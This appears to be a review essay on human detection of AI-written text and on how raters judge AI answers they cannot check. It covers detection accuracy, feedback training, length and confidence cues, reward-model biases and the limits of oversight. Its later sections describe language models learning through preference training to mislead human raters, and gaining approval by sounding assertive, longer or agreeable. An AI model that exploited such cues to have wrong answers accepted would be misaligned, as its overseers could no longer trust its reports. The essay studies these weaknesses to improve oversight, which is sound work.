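The way Russell and colleagues found their experts supports a weaker claim than their paper's title, which suggests that people who often write with ChatGPT are accurate at detecting AI-written text.

The researchers began with five freelancers. One of them edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly, so the researchers looked for similar people and hired ten more who often used AI, had edited its output and worked as writers or editors. These ten took a short test of five articles that most of the original group had got wrong, and five passed by getting at least four right. Those five judged the rest of the first batch, and four reached the required 54 out of 60. The copyeditor who later treated informality as a sign of human writing scored exactly 54.

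Six of the ten recruits with the right background did not qualify. They were not necessarily poor judges, because someone who judges 80% of such difficult articles correctly would still fail the short test about one time in four. Nobody knows how accurate the six would have been over 300 articles, and an average that leaves them out can't describe frequent users in general. Russell and colleagues say they were looking for the upper limit of human ability, and selecting the best readers makes sense for that purpose.

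Selection can also inflate scores by favouring lucky people. It probably didn't inflate them much here, because the experts did about as well on the next two batches, which weren't used to choose them.

The human articles were edited and proofread professional journalism, so the experts' sense of how people write may not carry over to student essays or emails. In a pilot test, the original five readers also judged stories, and the human ones came from a Reddit forum where people typed "u" for "you" and wrote in capitals. The four inexperienced readers recognised 62.5% of the AI stories. The paper's table also lists a "false positive rate" of around 80% for each of them and 93.3% for the future expert, which is hard to reconcile with the text's comment that the readers did better on stories. The column probably shows the share of human stories they recognised. If so, the inexperienced readers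 were right about 70% of the time on stories, against roughly 52% on articles, because the rough human writing gave them easier cues.

Other studies disagree about whether using AI helps people recognise its writing. A study of journal editors and reviewers by Silva and colleagues, summarised in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, found that those with experience of language models were more accurate. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), which tested people on fake product reviews, familiarity with language models made no difference. How the studies measured experience may partly explain the conflict, because someone can use a chatbot daily for recipes or code without examining its prose, while an editor who corrects its drafts repeatedly sees the patterns in its writing.

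Expertise in the subject seems to help less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction were close to chance at judging whether abstracts from their own field were AI-written. In a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, teachers also struggled to tell AI-written essays from those by learners of English. Experienced teachers did slightly better than novices on good essays, but they couldn't identify weak AI-written ones, perhaps because they didn't expect AI to write badly.

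### Specialists in nine languages

Wang and colleagues' study extends the evidence of high accuracy beyond five freelancers and English journalism to language-model specialists judging other kinds of text. The 19 judges ranged from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, and all had studied or worked with AI text. On answers from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, five of them each scored 99% or 100% when GPT-4o had written the AI answers. An undergraduate judged 99.8% of English peer reviews correctly.

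Most of their judgements used pairs of texts, which are easier to judge than single texts, so their overall average of 87.6% is not as close to that of Russell's experts as it looks. If all the judgements had used pairs, 87.6% would correspond to about 79% on single texts.

The specialists described five differences that recurred across languages. Human texts had more concrete detail and more signs of a particular culture or religion, and they varied more in length, structure and feeling. AI texts had tidier formatting and sometimes contained stray words from another language. These differences helped little with the Arabic tweets. The judge of those tweets recognised about 43% of the AI ones but also mistook 36% of the human ones for AI, a d' of about 0.2.

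Wang and colleagues did not test any laypeople, so their study can't show how much of the accuracy came from expertise. The judges saw a few labelled examples before some tasks, and the researchers say this raised accuracy. But the tasks with examples mostly used different texts from those without. The closest comparison is on the Zhihu answers, where accuracy was 99.6% without examples, leaving almost no room for improvement, and 100% with them.

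### What immediate feedback taught

The best evidence that ordinary readers can learn to detect AI text is *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. The researchers randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers, most of them young and university-educated, to judge texts with or without feedback.

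The researchers took Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, and asked GPT-4o to continue each one in the same style from its first 500 words. They cut the AI continuation and the real one to about 100 words and removed the formatting. Each participant saw 17 of these pairs, said which text was easier to read and which was written by a human, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After each answer, the feedback group saw both texts again with the correct labels, along with their score so far.

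Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group didn't improve. At that rate, the feedback group would have started at about 55% and finished at about 75%, although the actual scores varied too much to trace the improvement precisely.

The short exercise clearly improved accuracy, but it didn't make participants experts. Accuracy of 65% on pairs corresponds to a d' of about 0.5, or 61% accuracy on single texts. Russell's experts scored about 95% on their first batch, though they read whole articles, and the AI-written ones were in the AI's default style.

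Feedback seems to have worked mainly by weakening false beliefs. One, described earlier, was that the easier text is the human one. In the group without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier. Feedback cut this to 3.4 times, so participants still relied on the misleading cue, but less. People also expect AI text to be more static, formal and tightly connected than human text. The group without feedback did better when it was, but these differences hardly affected the group with feedback.

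The only stylistic difference that helped the feedback group was that some AI texts were less specific than the human ones. This agrees with what Wang's specialists noticed, but the result only just reached significance, and the researchers tested eight such differences. Nobody told the participants what to look for, so they may have learned other cues that the study didn't measure.

A few participants without feedback, but none with it, were wrong about most pairs, probably because they consistently applied a false rule. Among participants without feedback, those who agreed that AI writes grammatically were more accurate, which fits the mistake that Russell's inexperienced readers made.

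How often people used AI did not predict their accuracy in either group. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but the question about frequency covered any use of language models. The texts were also short, unformatted Czech passages that imitated existing styles, so chatbot habits had little chance to appear. Learning to recognise ChatGPT's usual English prose might not help much with them.

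### Why earlier training did little

Feedback did not help participants in Jakesch and colleagues' profile experiments, and Clark and colleagues had only slightly more success with training. They tried three kinds: written advice about cues, labelled examples with explanations, and labelled pairs to compare. Only the examples with explanations produced a significant improvement.

A more recent attempt to train readers also failed. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, 252 people in Britain judged replies to medical questions by doctors on Reddit and by GPT-3.5. Half of them first judged three practice replies, then saw the answers and notes on signs of AI, such as repetition and heavy use of words like "possible" and "may". The others judged the same practice replies without answers or notes. The training made no detectable difference, and neither did having the medical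 condition in question or living with someone who had it.

| Study | Training | Practice | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Labelled examples with explanations | 3 texts | Rose to about 55% |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Correct answer after each profile | 12 or 16 profiles, also the test | None found |
| *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* | Correct answers and notes | 3 texts | None found |
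| Milička and colleagues | Correct answer after each pair | 17 pairs, also the test | 65% with feedback, 55% without |

Three practice texts are too few to show reliably that a rule is bad. In the Czech study, participants found the human text easier to read about 30% of the time, so the rule "the easier text is human" was right in only about 30% of pairs. Such a rule has a 22% chance of being right more often than wrong over three pairs, and a 4% chance over 17.

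The amount of practice can't be the whole explanation, because Jakesch's participants had nearly as much as Milička's. The cues in Jakesch's profiles were weak, and participants saw one profile at a time. A reader who learns that a single profile was AI-written has to guess which features were signs of that, while a reader with a matched pair can look for what differs. Milička and colleagues add that Jakesch and colleagues say little about what their feedback looked like.

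The health study could also have missed a modest benefit from training. Each participant judged only three test replies, so the margin of error on the difference between trained and untrained people was around seven percentage points. The practice replies were about different medical problems from the test replies, and the faults marked in them may not have been common in the test replies.

Nobody has varied the number of examples, the use of pairs and the strength of the cues separately, so these explanations remain plausible guesses. How long the benefit lasts is also unknown. Milička's participants learned and took the test in one sitting, with text from a single model.

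### Confidence

Inexperienced readers of AI text are often badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Russell's four inexperienced readers were close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The experts were nearly always right, but their average confidence was only slightly higher, at 4.39.

The experts had some sense of when the task had become harder, even without feedback. Their confidence was between 4.38 and 4.48 in the first three batches, fell to 4.21 for o1-pro, and dropped further for the humanized articles, where 15% of the ratings were the lowest possible. Their average accuracy fell in the same two batches.

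Among the Czech participants, feedback changed how confidence related to accuracy but barely changed average confidence, which was 4.3 out of 7 without feedback and 4.2 with it. Without feedback, the surer participants were, the more often they were wrong, and at the top of the scale they were right less than half the time. They also answered faster when they felt sure. A strong impression that fits a false belief about AI would produce this pattern.

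With feedback, people who felt sure were usually right. In Milička and colleagues' regression, the relationship between confidence and accuracy differed between the groups with and without feedback. The two slopes are about three standard errors apart, which is unlikely to be chance. Feedback at least stopped higher confidence from meaning that a person was more likely to be wrong, though it isn't firmly established that accuracy rose with confidence in the feedback group (p = 0.086).

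In the study of fake product reviews, participants' confidence was well above their accuracy and did not correlate significantly with it. These participants also received no feedback, yet they became slightly faster and more accurate during the task while their confidence steadily fell. People may therefore begin to doubt themselves even when nobody corrects them.

A more fluent model may make people more confident when they mistake its text for human writing. In the Japanese study described in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, 403 people read one public comment from each of seven AI systems and one by a person. They judged the comment by OpenAI's o1 to be human 59% of the time and GPT-4o's 44% of the time, and they were somewhat more confident about o1's. They judged the human comment to be human only 45% of the time. Because the study used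 one text from each source, the difference between o1 and GPT-4o may come from the content of those comments rather than from the models.

### Would the experts still succeed?

Nobody appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with the models of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *A Penny for Your Prompts*, in which two raters looked for AI-written answers to a survey about drones and privacy. Of the respondents they suspected, 80% had also copied and pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI. The raters suspected six people without such evidence against them and did not suspect 11 people with it. These figures measure how well the raters' suspicions matched other clues, since the researchers never learned for certain who had used AI.

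The two raters agreed more about whether an answer was AI-written than about how polished or detailed it was, though answers from suspicious respondents scored higher for both polish and detail. Like Russell's experts, the raters may have based their overall judgments on more than the features they could name.

How well those experts would do today probably depends on how they adapt. Several of the words and habits in their guidebook have become less common in newer models, and vocabulary was the clue they mentioned most. When o1-pro appeared midway through the study, four of them coped but the copyeditor did not. Their vote stayed accurate because the five relied on different cues, but a change that removed several of those cues at once could mislead more of them.

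## What raters go by when they cannot check an answer

People who use a chatbot already know that an AI wrote the answer, but they usually need to know whether it is right. Raters face the same question. Someone who can run the code or look up the source can check directly, but a rater with three minutes and no background in tax law has to judge a tax answer by what is on the page, much as people do when they try to tell whether an AI wrote a text.

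The lens model still applies, but the hidden fact is now the quality of the answer. A rater who favours long answers will judge quality well when the length comes from useful detail, but not when it comes from padding.

### What people reward in an answer

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* provides the most detailed recent evidence on raters' cues. In it, Chen and colleagues analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, such as being factual, helpful or safe. They then held about six conversations each, in which up to four models answered their opening message and they scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

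Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of each answer. They designed seven to match the qualities in the survey. For factual content, for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words. The survey did not cover the other five, which included length and formatting. The researchers compared only answers to the same message, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

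| Feature | In the survey? | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as good writing | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with scores. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much as the seven that matched it. The model and screen position alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores within a conversation. Adding the seven survey features raised this to 22.6%, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and the best and worst answers to a message typically differed by 52 points, so length was one of many influences.

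Raters were not necessarily wrong to score longer answers higher, since a longer answer may contain more of what the person wanted. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct. Participants may have used length as a cue to accuracy, or the longer answers may really have been more accurate. When participants later chose between two answers from the same model, the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

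The PRISM answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, because the researchers capped their length. Readers may welcome an extra sentence in an answer that short but find it tiresome in one of 800 words.

### What raters say they want

On average, participants who called a quality important did not give clearly more weight to the text feature meant to measure it (a difference of 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). This resembles the gap between the cues people say they use and those they actually use when judging who wrote a text, but part of it comes from poor measures. For example, a count of numbers and capital letters is a weak indicator of whether an answer is factual, and it hardly predicted which answers participants found factual.

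Chen and colleagues therefore measured how highly other participants had rated each model on each quality. People who cared more about a quality gave higher scores to models that others rated highly for it, and this link was clearly stronger than the one with the text features. It seems that participants knew roughly which impressions mattered to them, but that their priorities could not be used to identify which text features produced those impressions.

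Participants who said they chose an answer for being factual usually also rated it as factual, but this reason was only weakly related to any measured feature of the answer, including length. Specific comments were more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer answer and only 7% for a shorter one, according to software that missed many indirect requests.

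### Formatting, fluency and agreement

Other studies have also found that raters prefer longer responses. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compared spoken conversations with AI, human raters favoured longer responses by 12.9% and AI raters by 17.3%.

People may favor formatted answers less than AI raters do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed people and five AI raters 30 pairs of answers in which only one answer had headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the AI raters chose the formatted answer more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as people did. The human rate is imprecise because there were only 30 pairs. A preference for formatting also isn't necessarily an error, since formatting can make an answer easier to use.

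Fluency is harder to study because nearly all AI answers are fluent. In an early study of ratings, fewer than 1% of answers had grammar or spelling problems, and these had no measurable effect on the scores. Fluency may still raise raters' opinion of every answer, right or wrong, but it can't help them choose between answers that are all fluent.

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to 2024 work by Sharma and others that Chen and colleagues cite. PRISM tests this only indirectly. In comparisons between answers from the same model, scores didn't depend on how closely the wording resembled the participant's self-description. But an answer can endorse someone's opinion without sounding like their self-description, so this is weak evidence against the earlier finding.

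### Answers that sound sure

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of ratings. It used models from 2023, such as Llama 2, and is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows how a cue can distort a judgement of fact. One group of crowdworkers scored answers for overall quality, and another marked specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

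Hosking and colleagues then told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. The crowdworkers never saw these instructions. The researchers checked a sample of answers themselves and compared the errors they found with those the crowdworkers had marked. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when an answer sounded assertive.

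Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also found fewer errors in answers with complex language, but the crowdworkers' error counts hardly changed with complexity, so they missed a valid cue. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks are only an estimate of how many errors the answers contained.

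Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. The correlation can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores, because a good answer may also strike people as more assertive. There is some evidence that people's overall impression of an answer affects their other ratings of it. Crowdworkers rated an answer as less factual when it had been written for a different request, although its facts were no worse. Apparently, once they had decided that an answer was bad, they expected to find errors in it.

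Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined the effect of confident wording separately from that of length. Their 301 participants estimated the probability that answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct, and most lacked the knowledge to check those answers. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more trust in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time. Someone choosing the answer to which the model had assigned the higher probability, which participants couldn't see, would have been right 75% to 78% of the time.

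In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave no reasons. Participants' trust rose with each increase in confidence or length. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for doing so was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference small enough to be chance.

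Participants had reason to trust "I am sure", since the phrase is informative when a knowledgeable person uses it. It was uninformative here because the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's probabilities. When they analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the probabilities, participants' trust followed correctness more closely. Participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, however, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person which answer is right.

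### Tests where the researchers know the answer

Researchers need a task with known answers to measure how often raters approve something false, because preference scores only measure what raters like. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and maths problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers. The last column of the table gives d', which here measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

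| What the rater saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided explanation persuaded people without informing them. Their figures only partly support this, because the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by four, so it helped somewhat. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, and even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. The firmer result is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever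 they were shown.

Whether participants found the reasoning helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. As with liking and authorship, it is unclear which came first, because someone who has accepted an answer may then describe the reasoning as helpful.

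Explanations can also raise confidence far more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Their average confidence was 3.21 out of 5 without the model's explanations and 4.38 with them. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which length had a less regular effect. Twenty-four people, most of whom analysed information or made decisions at work, judged 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. They recognised wrong answers an estimated 25% of the time when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium and 31% when they were long. They accepted correct answers 71% to 81% of the time.

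The advantage of medium length is doubtful, because only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and one unusually easy error could produce the peak. The overall failure to notice errors is more striking. The researchers had made these answers wrong by changing the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a reader could have found the error by comparing the two, without knowing anything else about the subject.

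People may also let an AI's answer replace their own judgement. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants who answered questions with an AI's help were right 67% of the time when the AI was right and 25% when it was wrong. An inconsistent explanation made them less confident but no more accurate.

### More time, more expertise

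Those participants had limited means of checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let 192 people question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

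After these conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the model's original answers. They moved towards the model's answer more when it was right than when it was wrong. But of the 192 questions the model originally got wrong, they answered only 72 correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Self-contradiction can therefore be a useful cue for raters who lack the relevant knowledge, but they have to question the model to expose it.

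In a second study, participants could research GPT-4's answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what they already think.

Experts miss errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims had known answers, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. The researchers had planted errors in four in five of these test claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 80%. The specialists must have missed between about a quarter of the planted errors (if they wrongly rejected every sound claim) and about half (if they accepted every sound claim). They had published research in the field,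 chosen the reports they felt surest about, and knew that their full payment depended on hidden tests.

The task was hard partly because a single claim can take hours to check. When the specialists instead reviewed evidence that AI systems had gathered for and against the existing verdicts, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9% after four rounds.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. This gives a d' of about 1.1, which means they could tell the two apart fairly well, but they leaned strongly towards approving what they saw. Noticing an error also had little effect on the experts' own ratings, which they revised in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

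These tests depend on planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the errors models make on their own. Even specialists can be unsure whether an ordinary claim is true. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged whether claims in AI news answers were factual, and their agreement was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement came from vague wording, as when experts differed on whether the evidence justified a claim about "most states".

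### How training passes a cue on

A rater's habits matter more once a reward model has learned them. Most reward models give each answer a score, r, and assume that the chance of a rater choosing answer a over answer b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%. Fitting these scores to raters' choices does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If raters favour longer answers, longer answers will tend to get higher scores.

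Suppose being correct adds 1 to an answer's score and each standard deviation of length adds 0.5. A right answer beats a wrong one of the same length 73% of the time. If the wrong answer is one standard deviation longer, this falls to 62%. At two standard deviations, the extra length adds as much as being correct, so each answer wins half the time. At three, the wrong answer wins 62% of the time.

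The example overstates how much correctness counts, because it assumes that raters can tell which answer is correct. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 60.4% of correct answers and 54.2% of wrong ones when they saw the answer alone. If an answer gets its point for seeming correct to people like them, being correct adds only about 0.06 points on average, and an eighth of a standard deviation of extra length is enough to cancel that.

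A developer can then use the reward model to choose which answers to train the language model on. In the simplest method, the language model writes two answers and the developer keeps the one with the higher score. Suppose one answer is right, the other is wrong, and their lengths are independent and normally distributed. If correctness adds a full point to the score, this method keeps the right answer 92% of the time. If correctness adds only 0.06 points, the method keeps the right answer 53% of the time, and the answers it keeps are more than half a standard deviation longer than average. A language model trained on those answers would learn to write longer ones but would learn very little about correctness.

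Real reward models show some of the same biases as raters. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced how often the models ranked it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they were hedged. Hosking and colleagues saw the same preference for assertive wording in crowdworkers, but the similarity doesn't show that the reward models got it from raters.

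Reward models no longer all favor longer answers. An older model in the test gave padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove that preference, gave them lower scores and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one. In the worked example, this would be like making the 0.5 negative, so that a right answer loses points for being thorough. Fein and colleagues reduced errors due to length and hedging by removing the corresponding signal inside the reward model. The same method worked poorly for the tendency to reward agreement with the user.

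Removing one cue can also increase the influence of another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that length, agreement with the user and expressed confidence are linked in reward models, so penalizing length may lead the language model to agree with users more and express more confidence. A developer who checks only whether answers have stopped getting longer would miss this.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training described here. Raters had a few minutes per task to judge whether outputs from before and after the training were correct. On questions about long stories, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model built for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with one trained on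 general preferences. On computer programs, where a simple automatic test replaced the reward model, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

These increases probably overstate what ordinary preference training does. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were an extreme case of a rater who can't check an answer, because they did not receive the stories at all and correctness could add almost nothing to the score.

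Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model and repeated the training with the general reward model. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had hardly changed in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human ratings, so nobody knows whether people would also have judged the corrected model's answers more accurately.

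## How far the authorship findings apply to overseeing AI, and what helps

In authorship experiments, where researchers know who wrote each text, unaided judges often give cues the wrong weight. Models can also produce the cues people trust, either because preference training rewarded them or because someone prompted for them. This suggests that when people overseeing AI can't verify an answer and rely mostly on these cues, their approval is weak evidence that the answer is right.

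One person's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is right. On Palod and colleagues' exam problems, people accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. By a rough calculation, an approval at those rates multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.1. If half of all the answers are right, an approved answer has a 53% chance of being right.

Some cues are harder to produce on purpose than others. A model can sound certain or add a typo on request, but it can't so easily make a faulty program pass a good test or make an invented quotation appear in the source. A rater who can run the test or open the source has better evidence than style. The argument therefore applies to raters who can't or don't make these checks.

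### Authorship is not correctness

A person and a machine can write the same sentence, so a text may contain no evidence of which one wrote it. But a false claim conflicts with the facts, and a reader who knows something about the subject may notice. Only experiments on correctness, not authorship, can show how often readers notice false claims and which cues indicate a right answer.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In the first two experiments, 251 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. The first question they discussed was one the student had answered confidently. When the model argued for a different answer to that question, it persuaded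 the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

The student had been unsure about the last question, and on it the model was no more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one. In the first experiment, it persuaded 82% of students when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The objection therefore has some merit for raters who know the subject, but raters who don't know it seem to be in much the same position as people guessing who wrote a text.

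### More time and better sources

The typical verdict in the dating and freelance profile experiments took 14 seconds, whereas a professional reviewer may have an hour and sources to consult. Sources help, but they don't make people reliable. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, asked 475 people to check sentences from Google Gemini's answers using online research. The average rating was right 75.1% of the time. An AI rater that also searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, so accepting its verdicts would have been more accurate.

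Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether any method of oversight works better than this kind of deference. Participants in their study became more confident in a model's wrong answers after researching them online.

Professional reviewers may also check less carefully than the objection assumes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people review cases in which a court can rule against a defendant who hasn't responded. Even without AI help, participants rejected invalid cases at a higher rate than the court did. This is a reason not to assume that real reviews are more thorough than experimental ones, though it doesn't explain why the court's rate was lower.

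### Readers who learned from known answers

Russell and colleagues' experienced readers succeeded, which shows that people can learn valid cues. But those readers had worked with AI text whose source they knew, so they had labelled examples to learn from. The Czech participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* also improved only when they were told the correct answers. Raters may therefore be unable to learn this way when nobody can establish which answers are right.

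Jones and colleagues tested the importance of feedback directly in a third experiment. An AI adviser discussed four questions with each student, arguing either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Only some students found out the correct answer after each discussion. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that students had been 95% sure of on average. The table shows how many students abandoned that answer.

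| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, which supports the reply. But the feedback mainly taught students whether to trust the adviser. After seeing it be right four times, two-thirds of students accepted a false answer in place of a true one. People would likewise come to trust a model that was right whenever they could check its answers and wrong when they couldn't.

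Raters sometimes do get feedback. Faulty programs eventually fail, and an employer can include questions with known answers among the real ones. Practice may also help. The accuracy of unaided raters in Jain and colleagues' pool rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round, although the improvement could partly be due to differences in who took part.

It is less certain that lessons from answers people can check apply to answers they can't. Laubrock tested something similar by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a language model's training. The model became better at recognising AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it then sorted chat messages the wrong way round. People may not generalise as the model did, but Russell's copyeditor made a comparable mistake when a new model wrote informally.

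### Narrower questions and more votes

Raters can answer some narrow questions better than a broad one. For example, the rule based on nonsense and repetition classified 58.8% of Jakesch and colleagues' profiles correctly. Current models seldom write nonsense, so other tasks need different questions.

The legal study divided each case into separate requirements, such as whether a document had a particular defect. An AI assistant made the 204 participants faster and more accurate. Some relied on it too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes. The study recommends looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one.

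People who check an assistant's findings one by one can still miss what it left out. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 51% of the planted errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those where it overlooked something.

Another remedy is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If five judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

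10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Each judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 45% | 41% |
| 55% | 59% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

Majority voting helps good judges much more than poor ones. If each judge is right 55% of the time, it would take about 160 independent judges for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Judges who are usually wrong do even worse as a group than individually. Russell's experts were right about 91% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been wrong on about two of the 300 articles, close to the one it actually got wrong.

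Shared errors don't cancel out. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of correctness, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies:

variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K

Here K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0.2, the average vote of five judges varies as much as that of 2.8 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is five in this example. In practice, the best panel of three models scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model.

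People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In Jain and colleagues' study, each sentence had about five ratings, and using the majority rating raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If the raters had been equally skilled and their errors independent, accuracy would have reached about 90%. Some sentences were probably difficult for everyone, or led several people to the same misleading search results.

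### Detection software and language models as judges

Software can judge authorship itself much better than most people can. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, reviews and résumés. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote the AI passages. One commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It also worked well on most passages under 50 words and on text altered by a "humanizer", a tool for disguising AI writing.

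Two other commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, were less reliable on very short or disguised text. Jabarian and Imas considered the free detector, RoBERTa, unsuitable for important decisions.

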